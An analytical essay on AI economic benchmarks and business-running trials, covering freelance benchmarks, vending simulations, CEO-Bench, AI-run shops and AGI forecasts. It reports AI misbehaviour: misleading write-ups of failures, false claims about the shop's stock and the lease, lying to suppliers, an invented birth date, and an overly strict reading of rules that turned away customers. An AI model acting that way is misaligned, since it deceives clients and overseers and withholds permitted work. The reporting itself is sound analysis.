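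These conditions probably caused some false failures, but not many. When the organizers later installed more software and greatly extended the time limit, Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%, mainly because its work wasn't good enough.

The Center for AI Safety made larger changes for the July tests. It introduced the 24-hour limit and the critic, and ran the models in Claude Code and Codex, the programming agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. It also tested new models at the same time, and its results don't separate the effect of the new models from the effect of the other changes.

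The results allow a rough estimate of how much the models and the testing conditions each contributed. Opus 4.8 completed 20 projects in July, twice as many as Opus 4.6 in February. Fable 5 then completed 38 with the same scaffold and time limit as Opus 4.8. If the better conditions caused all of the first increase, the conditions and the model contributed about equally to the rise from 10 to 38, because each roughly doubled the number. The models' true share was probably larger, since Opus 4.8 was presumably better than Opus 4.6. Fable 5's higher budget may have helped it, but the Center for AI Safety raised the budget because Fable 5 costs more for the same amount of text.

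The model seems to explain even more of the November rise. In Anthropic's results, Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%, while Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. All three came out within a few months of each other, so a general improvement in scaffolds would not explain why Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as the others.

The rise on APEX-Agents is harder to explain. In February, Brand and Burnham suspected that the benchmark's 79 special-purpose tools were holding models back. Many of these tools repackaged standard programming tools that models could already use. If Mercor's revision fixed this, some of the 45-point rise would reflect ability the models already had.

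### Why a high score would not mean replacing jobs

Brand and Burnham wrote their analysis for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on the three benchmarks rise. But they argue that even very high scores would not show that AI could replace whole jobs, because somebody has already done much of the job before the test begins.

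In all three benchmarks, the agent receives one set of instructions, works alone and submits a result. Real clients change their minds, explain what they meant and ask for revisions. In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the agent gets the files it needs and little else, whereas an employee has to find the right documents among many and know the company's policies. APEX-Agents does make the agent search through many files, but it still states the task clearly. None of the benchmarks tests whether the agent can decide which work is worth doing.

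The Remote Labor Index also excludes projects that require talking to a client, such as tutoring, and those that require a team, such as project management. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with a perfect score could still do worse than people at the excluded work. The objection is weaker for freelance work than for office jobs, since freelancers often start with a short brief and little knowledge of the client's business.

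Brand and Burnham compare the likely effect to what had already happened in programming. People would spend less time producing things themselves and more time planning, giving instructions and checking the results. A graphic designer might hand an animation to an AI but would still have to find out what the client wants and notice when the logo is wrong.

Epoch AI later tested this on its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards required of a human employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). However, a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes.

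In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A client who saw only the well-written report could easily have believed it. This kind of mistake is more worrying than a crude error because finding it may require redoing part of the work.

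GPT-6 Astra's failure on all 11 of Epoch AI's tasks is weaker evidence of its limits than it seems. It succeeds on about 21% of tasks in the Remote Labor Index, and if Epoch AI's tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have failed all 11 in about 7% of cases. Bad luck could therefore explain the result, but it is more likely that the tasks were harder or the standards stricter. Epoch AI had also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and dropping tasks once AI can do them keeps the measured success rate low even as AI improves.

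*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a follow-up test of six models, including the two newer ones named in its title. None met the standard for Epoch AI's employees. A model can match professionals on four in ten freelance projects and still fall short of that standard.

### The case for taking the scores seriously

The critics described the benchmarks accurately, but progress was faster than they seemed to expect. In February, Brand and Burnham thought the Remote Labor Index would probably take the longest of the three benchmarks to reach its ceiling, because its projects were long and AI was weak at visual work. It may still be the last to do so, but within nine months the top score had risen tenfold. After that rise, the 2.5% score was no longer good evidence that AI would be no threat to freelancers for years.

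In *Import AI 464*, Clark (2026) saw the July results as a significant improvement in AI's ability to automate freelance projects. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Fable models, but the Center for AI Safety's human evaluations support that view. Mowshowitz called the November increase large and important, and concluded from it that Fable 5.2 could do previously impossible tasks.

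The variety of projects also makes the rise harder to dismiss. Unlike Deep Blue or Waymo's cars, the agents that improved on the Remote Labor Index are general-purpose models, and they work on projects ranging from jewelry to floor plans. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI able to automate *all* current remote work, without special preparation for the test, would probably have many of people's general abilities and could learn new jobs. This is plausible, but the benchmark covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and completing 41% of its projects is far from automating all remote work.

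Mollick (2026) reached a similar judgment from using the model. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer, and wrote that Fable 5.2 was "almost" there. He added that his definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. Results on the Remote Labor Index are roughly consistent with "almost", since a system that met his definition should match professionals on more than half of the projects.

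The odds of success on a project rose 27-fold between October 2025 and November 2026, from about 1:39 to 0.7:1. At that rate, the top score would reach 90% around the end of summer 2027. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because poor working conditions lowered the early scores and developers can fix those conditions only once. The remaining projects may also require abilities that improve more slowly, such as hearing music accurately.

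### Do the scores predict economic effects?

A rising score should affect the economy once using AI saves more time than checking its work takes. A client could try an AI first on every job and hire a freelancer only when the AI fails. For a typical project of 11.5 hours, a 2.5% success rate would save an average of 17 minutes of human work, while the original evaluators needed about 11 minutes to check each result. A 41.3% success rate would save an average of almost five hours. Checking would take a real client longer, because the evaluators could compare each result with a professional's finished version. But AI could become worth trying well before it succeeds most of the time.

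Failed attempts add to the cost of each success. If Fable 5 had spent its whole $150 budget on every project, each success would have cost about $950, while the freelancers had charged about $600 on average. At a 41.3% success rate, each success would cost about $360 on the same budget. These are upper limits, since many projects finish under budget, but they suggest that AI went from poor value to fairly good value during 2026.

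Hong and colleagues suggest that economic effects have so far lagged behind benchmark scores because work that is 65% right still needs a person to find and fix the mistakes, so it saves much less than 65% of the labor. They expect people to hand over each task completely once AI reaches a human standard on it, as Epoch AI has partly done with simple charts. If so, the effects may remain small for a while and then grow quickly.

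Programming is the best place to look for effects, because programmers adopted AI agents early. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that AI can speed up programming without an obvious loss of quality. But the study covers only one company, and the developers could have met the order partly by splitting their work into smaller changes.

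A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. The gap between coding and releases could arise because coding is only part of the work. For example, if coding accounts for 36% of the effort behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, releases would rise by 30%.

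That result supports Brand and Burnham's view that AI speeds up isolated tasks more than whole jobs. Some of the extra code may still be useful because it improves existing programs, which a count of releases would not capture. The result also reflects the AI tools in use during the study, and newer agents may be able to do more of the testing and planning.

The employment figures are harder to interpret. A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, covered in Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from hires that companies never made, and the report names AI as a possible cause.

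The timing suggests that AI agents did not start the decline. In April 2023 the best public chatbot was GPT-4, and two and a half years later the best agent could complete only one freelance project in 40. Companies may have hired fewer people because they expected AI to improve, or because chatbots made existing employees faster, and an automation rate would not measure either effect. They may also have cut back because they had hired too many people during the pandemic, or because borrowing had become more expensive. The pre-pandemic trend is only a guess at how many jobs there would have been without AI.

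Freelance marketplaces could provide a better comparison. If the Remote Labor Index measures what clients will accept, prices and job postings should fall first in categories where AI succeeds most often, such as logo design and audio editing, and later where it still fails, such as music transcription. An equal fall in every category would suggest another cause.

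## Running a business as a test

In the paid-work benchmarks, a client has already decided what work is worth doing and written it down. The owner of a new business must instead find something that strangers will pay for, sell it for more than it costs to provide, and cope when a supplier disappears or a customer wants a refund. Profit is also a simple score that doesn't require a panel of evaluators.

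Since 2025, researchers have put AI agents in charge of simulated companies, office shops, a store, a café and, at the end of November 2026, 15 small online businesses. In a popular vending machine simulation, the best models now multiply their starting money more than thirtyfold. But in another simulation, a short list of fixed rules earned more than any model, and all 15 of the online businesses lost money.

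### The modern Turing test

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed the best-known business test in July 2023. He thought chatbots would soon pass Turing's conversation test, if they hadn't already, and that passing it would not show what AI could achieve in the world. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman (2023) suggested a "modern Turing test" in which an AI would receive $100,000 and the instruction "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months".

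To succeed, the AI would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers and shipping companies, negotiate contracts, and create and run advertising campaigns. Suleyman allowed a person to approve the AI's decisions at various points, open a bank account and sign the contracts, but the AI would do the rest. That comes close to an end-to-end test. However, a person who rejects every bad idea contributes a good deal of business judgment, and the proposal doesn't limit how many decisions the person may reject.

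Suleyman meant the test to measure capability, not intelligence. He wanted to know whether a machine could have a meaningful effect on the world, regardless of how it worked internally. He called a system that could do this "artificial capable intelligence" and placed it between the chatbots of 2023 and AGI, which he expected much later. He therefore did not claim that a pass would prove AGI. It would be a warning that AI could do most of a company's work under a small team of human managers.

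His wording needs to be more precise before anyone could score the test. It does not require the AI to earn the money legally, so an AI could pass by taking payment for goods it never sends. "Make $1 million" could also refer to sales or to profit. Suppose an AI starts with $100,000, repeatedly spends all its cash on stock and sells the stock for 25% more than it cost, and has no other expenses. After five rounds its sales would total just over $1 million, but it would have only $305,000 in cash. It would need 11 rounds to reach $1 million in cash.

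If the AI must end up with $1 million in hand, the test is very hard. Growing tenfold in four months means growing by 78% every month, which few human retailers manage. Passing would be strong evidence of business ability, unless the AI got lucky, but failing would be weak evidence against it because most capable people would fail too.

In 2023, Suleyman thought a system like this could be "as little as two years away". By December 2026, Make Me a Million-Bench, a much smaller imitation of his test, had not produced a profitable business.

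### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, began with a simulation. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent gets $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and its score is its bank balance after a simulated year. The agent searches the internet for suppliers, orders goods by email, moves them from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

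Drawing on its experience with real machines, Andon Labs made this second version messier than the first. Some suppliers overcharge or switch the goods after agreeing on a price. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers demand costly refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so an agent also has to pursue one goal for a long time without losing track of what it has ordered and promised.

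The table shows selected results from late 2026. The scores for GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and those for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

| Player | Average final balance | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
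| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 19 |
| Strong human strategy (estimate) | about $63,000 | 126 |

The order at the top is uncertain. Gemini 4 Carbon leads GPT-6 Astra by $970, less than the $1,074 margin of error that Andon Labs gives for GPT-6 Astra alone. Both models are still far below the human figure of $63,000, which Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains is Andon Labs' estimate, not an actual player's score. If the estimate is right, the best model earns about a quarter of what a skilled person could. The record has been rising by about $822 a month, and at that pace it would not reach the human figure until 2031.

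Running the models costs much less than they earn in the simulation. A simulated year costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra.

Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the Remote Labor Index by a wide margin, came only 12th. According to Andon Labs, the model recognized the test and remembered reading the paper about it, including how the simulation calculates demand for each product. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and treated customers' complaints as exam questions. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and bargained weakly, so it paid about 40% more than necessary. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the low score, since the model also had trouble keeping track of things.

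Fable 5.2 was right that somebody had planned the bankruptcies and complaints. But its score may understate how well it would run a real vending machine, where suppliers don't go bankrupt as part of a test. A score could also overstate a model's ability, because a model that remembers the demand formula could use it to set better prices than it could in a real shop.

### CEO-Bench and the rule-based program

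Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) at Princeton built a more complicated simulation in *CEO-Bench*. They criticized Vending-Bench for using a language model to play the suppliers, because this may reward an agent for promises that no real supplier would accept. Andon Labs itself has found agents getting discounts by lying about what other suppliers charge.

In CEO-Bench, an AI agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions, for 500 simulated days. The simulation runs almost entirely on fixed formulas. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. The agent's score is the company's cash at the end, and the run stops if the cash falls below zero. The agent can use 34 tools to set prices, buy advertising, pay for research and negotiate with large customers, and it can write its own programs to analyze the company's records.

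The customers belong to 26 groups that differ in how much they will pay and how good they need the product to be. Each customer subscribes if the product is good enough for its price. The agent cannot see these preferences and has to infer them from cancellations, support requests and posts on a simulated social network. Spending on research may take weeks to pay off. Meanwhile, competitors improve their products, tastes change and the economy goes through booms and slumps.

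Chen and colleagues gave 16 models three attempts each and ranked them by their best one:

| Player | Final cash, best attempt | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | $15.76 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 of 3 |

Qwen 3.7 Max did better than the other 12 models, four of which went bankrupt every time. Only the top three models made money, and a program that did not use a language model outperformed all three.

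The program follows a few simple rules. It keeps prices, usage limits and the product's quality tier fixed, spends its advertising and development money on a small number of customer groups, and adjusts its computing capacity to match recent use. It doesn't read complaints or make forecasts, whereas the best models did both. Fable 5 wrote code to predict its cash under different rates of customer loss.

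The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models, so it doesn't show that simple rules are better than AI at running companies. Chen and colleagues designed the program knowing how the simulation worked, tried many combinations of settings and kept the best. The models had to learn about the market while running the company, and a model that could practice first would probably do better. The result still shows that a system can do very well on CEO-Bench without general intelligence, because the program reached $16 million and cannot do anything else.

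A much higher score would be more informative, because an agent that earned several hundred million dollars would have found opportunities that those simple rules missed. Chen and colleagues estimate the maximum possible earnings at around $2.2 billion, about 140 times what the program made.

The models were also unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two attempts ended in bankruptcy after about 190 days, so its average was only $3.8 million if a bankruptcy counts as zero. Both models did worse in coding scaffolds (Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex) than with the simple scaffold Chen and colleagues wrote. The researchers suspect that the instructions in Claude Code and Codex are too specific to programming.

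*CEO Arena* (2026) uses a similar simulation in which several companies compete in the same market. It compares eight modern language models with a fixed set of rules that its designers chose in advance, without any models in the market. The rules could not react to rivals' plans. Each player ran 24 companies for 500 simulated days. The rules never went bankrupt and finished fourth out of nine, behind three models and ahead of five.

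### Project Vend and the newsroom machine

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs moved the vending machine test from simulation to a real shop with Project Vend. A modified version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, ran the small shop in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic chose a vending business because it is fairly simple, which made it a good first test of whether an AI can manage money and stock for weeks.

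Claudius lost money. Anthropic later recounted that employees talked it into selling them products, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss, and that it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. For a second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs upgraded the model and made other changes.

Andon Labs also placed machines elsewhere. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven machines, more than 500 customers and over $14,000 in sales, or about $2,000 per machine. These figures are sales, not profits. The agents chose the products, prices and suppliers, but Andon Labs placed orders and restocked the machines for a fee when an agent asked for help.

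Late in 2025, Claudius took over a machine in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*, with $1,000 and a limit of $80 per order. Within days, reporters had persuaded it to cut every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and bottles of wine, and then gave them away. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that the business ended more than $1,000 in the red. Anthropic concluded that its agents needed substantial human support even with new tools and better business logic.

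The reporters were unusually difficult customers, since most people don't spend days arguing with a vending machine. Even so, the newsroom trial exposed a weakness that Vending-Bench 2 would probably have missed. The simulation includes dishonest suppliers and customers who want refunds, but no group working together to persuade the agent not to charge. Any shop with a public chat window could attract such a group once word spread. A human manager might sell a tungsten cube too cheaply, but would be very unlikely to give away a games console because a customer had a clever argument.

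### A store and a café

Within a year, the office machines led to AI-run stores and cafés, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. In April 2026, Andon Labs announced Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease. Andon Labs told Luna, an agent based mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to do whatever it liked with the space and make a profit.

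Luna chose the type of shop, ordered the stock, set the prices and had an artist paint its logo on a wall. It arranged trash collection, a security system and an internet connection. It advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by video call with its camera off, and hired two full-time employees. According to PYMNTS, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson thinks Luna had a better understanding of how much money it had than the earlier vending agents, which had kept buying as they approached bankruptcy.

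Luna made some mistakes that a human manager would be unlikely to make. It told a reporter that the shop sold tea, which it did not. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan while working through a website's list of countries, and it booked an early-morning Sunday delivery without checking that anyone would be there. It also claimed to have signed the lease, which only a person could legally do. Andon Labs formally employs the two workers and guarantees their wages, so their pay does not depend on Luna's performance.

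Andon Labs then leased a café in Stockholm and gave an agent called Mona a budget and full authority over its operations. Two weeks after the café opened, PYMNTS described business as booming (*Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, 2026).

Strong early sales are weak evidence that an AI can run a café. A busy café can still lose money after paying rent and wages, and some of an AI-run café's first customers probably came because an AI was running it, an attraction that would fade if such cafés became common. Andon Labs says it runs its San Francisco shop to find out how agents fail, not as a commercial venture. Both businesses have been useful for that purpose. They are harder to interpret as tests of business ability, because there is only one of each and no similar shop with a human manager to compare it with.

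### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Make Me a Million-Bench, or MMM-Bench, made comparison easier by giving several models the same money, tools and time. Andon Labs gave three models five businesses each, with $1,000 per business. The businesses opened on November 30, 2026, and ran for 77 hours. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) had already described a smaller trial, in which seven agents with $300 each earned nothing in 72 hours.

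In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), the models had to come up with their own business ideas. Each business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, a website, a browser and email, and the model could start additional agents to help. The rules barred the businesses from contacting strangers to make sales and required them to offer easy refunds and deliver within 24 hours. They also had to sell something that a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot, which excluded much of what a language model can produce most easily.

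Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* gives the loss for every business:

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of the five businesses | $18, $30, $64, $81, $254 | $95, $104, $134, $177, $503 | $130, $265, $273, $303, $311 |
| Average loss | $89 | $203 | $256 |
| Sales | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Revenue | $0 | $698 | $128 |

The official ranking is by average profit, so GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and read the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. It also refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business. According to Andon Labs, Astra had worked out that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) adds that Andon Labs attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data.

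Astra's conclusion was nevertheless correct for this contest. An agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all 15 businesses. Most new businesses lose money in their first three days because they pay for a website and advertising before they have regular customers. A score based on profit after 77 hours therefore penalizes the spending that a business needs to grow.

Fable 5.2 did much more business. Two of its companies brought in most of its revenue. One sold reports that builders need for energy permits, and took in $316 from four sales. The other printed funeral programs at short notice, and took in $338 from two sales. The funeral business also had the biggest loss of all, because it spent about $840.

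All 12 sales in the contest came through Google ads. Fable 5.2 turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At that rate, its 11 sales would have taken about 650 clicks. Chance could have affected a rate based on so few sales, but a true rate above about 3% would be unlikely to produce only 11 sales from that many clicks. The shops were also new and had no reviews, which would put off customers even if a person ran them.

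Fable 5.2's low conversion rate accounts for nearly all of its losses. Its five businesses spent about $1,711 and took in $698. At a 4% rate, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, reducing the combined loss to about $70, assuming the extra orders cost nothing to fill. On these figures, Andon Labs' conclusion that models cannot yet run a profitable business but are getting close seems fair for Fable 5.2. But the published losses leave out the cost of running the models. If that came to a few hundred dollars per business, a 4% conversion rate would still have left the businesses far from profitable.

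### Chance in the ranking

Five businesses per model are too few to settle who did best. The average losses of Fable 5.2 and Astra differ by about $113, but the results for each model vary widely. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is $171 for Fable 5.2 and $95 for Astra. The standard error of the difference indicates how much the gap would vary if Andon Labs repeated the contest many times:

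√(171²/5 + 95²/5) ≈ $88

The gap is only about 1.3 standard errors. Its 95% confidence interval runs from Astra losing $325 less than Fable 5.2 to losing $99 more.

Shuffling the results gives a similar answer without assuming anything about how losses are distributed. These ten losses can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways. In 64 of those, about one in four, the averages differ by at least as much as they did in the contest, so a gap this large could easily arise between two equally good models.

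A single business, the funeral programs, raised Fable 5.2's average loss from $128 to $203. If the true gap between the models is $113 and their results vary as much as they did here, Andon Labs would need about two dozen businesses per model to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Astra's advantage over Gemini 4 Neon is clearer. Their averages differ by $167, about three times the standard error of $54. But since spending less was enough to do better, the gap mostly shows that Astra spent more cautiously than Neon.

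The evidence that Fable 5.2 sold more is stronger than the evidence that Astra lost less. Four of Fable 5.2's five businesses made a sale, and none of Astra's did. If the two models had been equally likely to sell, all four successful businesses would have belonged to the same model only about 5% of the time. But Fable 5.2 spent several times as much as Astra, which might also have made sales if it had bought more ads.

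### Simulated and real profits

Models from the same companies did much better in simulation than in the real world. Fable 5.2 turned $500 into $9,628 in a simulated year but lost about a fifth of its money in 77 real hours. GPT-6 Astra multiplied its money by 31 in the simulation, but its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, failed to sell anything in the real world.

Time explains part of the difference. A year gives an agent many chances to reinvest its earnings, while 77 hours may not allow even one. CEO-Bench provides some evidence for this. When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation from 500 days to 50, none of the models they tested finished with more money than it started with, even though the simulated world was otherwise the same. A fair comparison would need real businesses that run for months.

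But time cannot be the whole explanation, because the vending simulation also removes some of the hardest work. The product category is fixed, the machine is already on a street with foot traffic, and customers will buy a soda if the price is reasonable. The agent's job is to buy well and keep the machine full. In MMM-Bench, the models had to find out what people wanted and decide what to sell, and that decision probably mattered more than anything else. They also had to get strangers to trust a website that was a day or two old.

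The real trials have also varied in difficulty. Anthropic's employees were a captive market who found the machine amusing, but they were keen to trick it. The online businesses had ordinary customers and had to pay for every click. These differences make it hard to compare a loss of a few hundred dollars in one setting with a loss in another.

Simulations differ on which models are best. Fable 5 was the top model in CEO-Bench, but its successor, Fable 5.1, earned only $5,422 in Vending-Bench 2, less than half as much as Claude Opus 5. It is more likely that the two simulations test different skills, though the updated model may have been worse at business. CEO-Bench favors agents that write programs to analyze data, while Vending-Bench favors those that haggle well by email. A real shopkeeper needs both skills, and also has to notice when a customer is taking advantage.

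Simulations are still useful for some purposes. They are cheap, they can repeat a whole year many times, and a bad decision in one doesn't hurt anybody. An agent that goes bankrupt in CEO-Bench is probably not ready to run a software company. But a large simulated profit is weak evidence that the agent could make a real one, and the fixed rules that did well in CEO-Bench would not help in thinking of a business to start.

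### The work left to people

None of the real businesses ran entirely without people, though their part changed from one trial to the next:

| Trial | What the agent decided | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend and other office machines, 2025 | Products, prices and suppliers | Placed orders and restocked on request |
| *Wall Street Journal* machine, 2025 | Prices and purchases | Gave substantial support, by Anthropic's account |
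| Andon Market, 2026 | Type of shop, stock, prices and hiring | Signed the lease, employed the staff and worked in the shop |
| Stockholm café, 2026 | Daily operations, within a budget | Signed the lease and did the physical work |
| MMM-Bench, 2026 | Business ideas, websites, prices and advertising | Dealt with some tasks that the models passed on |

Some of the human help an AI agent needs has no bearing on its ability. An agent can't sign a lease because the law doesn't recognize its signature, and it can't restock a machine because it has no hands. A business owner who uses a wheelchair and employs someone to fill the shelves is still running the business. Suleyman's test allows this kind of help by letting a person open the bank account.

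Help with decisions is different, though it isn't always easy to distinguish from other kinds of help. Faisal describes MMM-Bench as allowing no human help, but also reports that Astra filed 21 requests for it. Gemini 4 Neon handled some tasks itself that the other models sent to a person, but it was less careful with them and twice entered an invented birth date on a form. Counting requests for help would make Neon look like the most capable of the three models, even though Astra made some of its requests because it refused to agree to terms on someone else's behalf.

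Andon Labs also made some of the most important decisions before the agents started. It chose San Francisco and Stockholm, picked the premises and decided how much money to risk. A person opening a first shop has to make those choices, and a bad location can ruin a well-run business. In future trials, researchers could give the agent a sum of money and let it find the premises, with a person only signing the documents. They could also publish a log of every human action, sorted into physical work, legal formalities and advice, so that readers could judge how much of any profit was due to the AI.

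## Economic tests in forecasts and contracts

Readers of a business trial's log can disagree about how much of the profit was due to the AI, but the parties to a bet or contract need a single answer because it determines who owes money. The bet or contract therefore has to define general AI in advance or name the people who will decide what counts. Survey researchers have a similar problem, since an average of forecast dates means little if respondents had different events in mind.

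### The Metaculus questions

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast future events. The easier of its two best-known questions about general AI, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, originally asked about "artificial general intelligence" without the word "weakly". It requires one system to do four things that a typical college-educated person can do easily, which *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarizes:

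- Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal.
- Score at least 90% on a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a multiple-choice test that requires knowledge about the world.
- Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams.
- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

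The system must also be "unified", so that it could, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game. This rules out a package of four specialized programs.

These tasks cover only a small part of what people mean by general AI, and language models were already making the written ones look easier. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) set a higher standard. The question opened in August 2020, but its present criteria mention a programming benchmark from 2021, so somebody must have rewritten them after forecasting began. They no longer have to be easy for a typical graduate. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a play-money betting site, describes them as "completable by at least some humans". A unified system must:

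- Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose it and can send text, images and audio.
- Assemble a "circa-2021 Ferrari 312 T4 1:8 scale automobile model", or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. The system may use any suitable robot body.
- Answer at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and average at least 90%.
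- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, the programming benchmark, on the first attempt.

Only the model car task resembles manual work, and neither question requires the system to earn money. The rules still show how hard it is to write a criterion that strangers will accept.

### Which criteria AI has met

Ethan Mollick listed three of the weak criteria as met in March 2026, including the Turing test, according to the AI-generated news article *The Threshold of Weak AGI* (Smith, 2026). Whether the Turing test has been met is open to dispute. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) describes it as the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only one with an opponent. Metaculus's moderators noted that judges in past Loebner contests had put Winograd questions to the chatbots, and they decided that the judges must be reasonably well informed and try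 to expose the machine. GPT-4.5 won five-minute games that consisted largely of small talk, which probably doesn't meet that standard.

*Montezuma's Revenge* is an odder obstacle, because AI companies have little reason to train a chatbot on an Atari game. Specialized programs beat the game years ago with far more than 100 hours of practice, but the question requires the same system to pass the written tests. One bettor in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet no because of the game and the "unified" rule.

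On the harder question, current models can very likely meet the programming standard and the 90% average on MMLU. The 75% minimum in every subject is less certain because the exam's answer key contains mistakes, especially in virology, so a system that gave the right answers would lose points. The two-hour Turing test and the model car are the main obstacles. Figure's household robots can often tidy a living room, but assembling the small parts of a model car takes much more precision.

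The median forecasts have not moved steadily in one direction:

| Question | Forecasters at the time | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | About 1,550 | December 11, 2026 |
| Weakly general AI | About 1,700 | April 11, 2028 |
| General AI | About 1,500 | April 4, 2030 |
| General AI | About 1,800 (March 2026) | September 2032 |
| General AI | About 1,900 (late 2026) | April 15, 2030 |

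The weak question's median on Metaculus later moved back by 16 months even though AI kept improving, probably because forecasters were increasingly predicting when somebody would get around to finishing the list. The harder question's median moved 29 months earlier between the March and late-2026 figures, returning almost exactly to where it had been. People often quote this date as a forecast of AGI, but it also depends on progress in robotics and on somebody organizing the tests.

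Passing might not convince people that a system is AGI either. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders put a 76% chance on the market's creator not regarding the winning system as AGI. That estimate is weak evidence because only a handful of people bet, but the worry is reasonable.

### Every task or every occupation

The largest surveys of AI researchers ask about human work as a whole instead of using such lists. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers from the fall of 2023. One group estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group estimated when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do every *occupation* better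 and more cheaply. The second definition is Nilsson's employment test with the required fraction set at 100%. Both definitions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The researchers' forecasts were nevertheless decades apart, as they had been in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, and in 2022:

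| Survey | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 | About 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The difference between tasks and whole jobs cannot explain this, because both questions are about 100%. A machine that can do most tasks may still fail at most jobs, but one that can do every task can also do every job.

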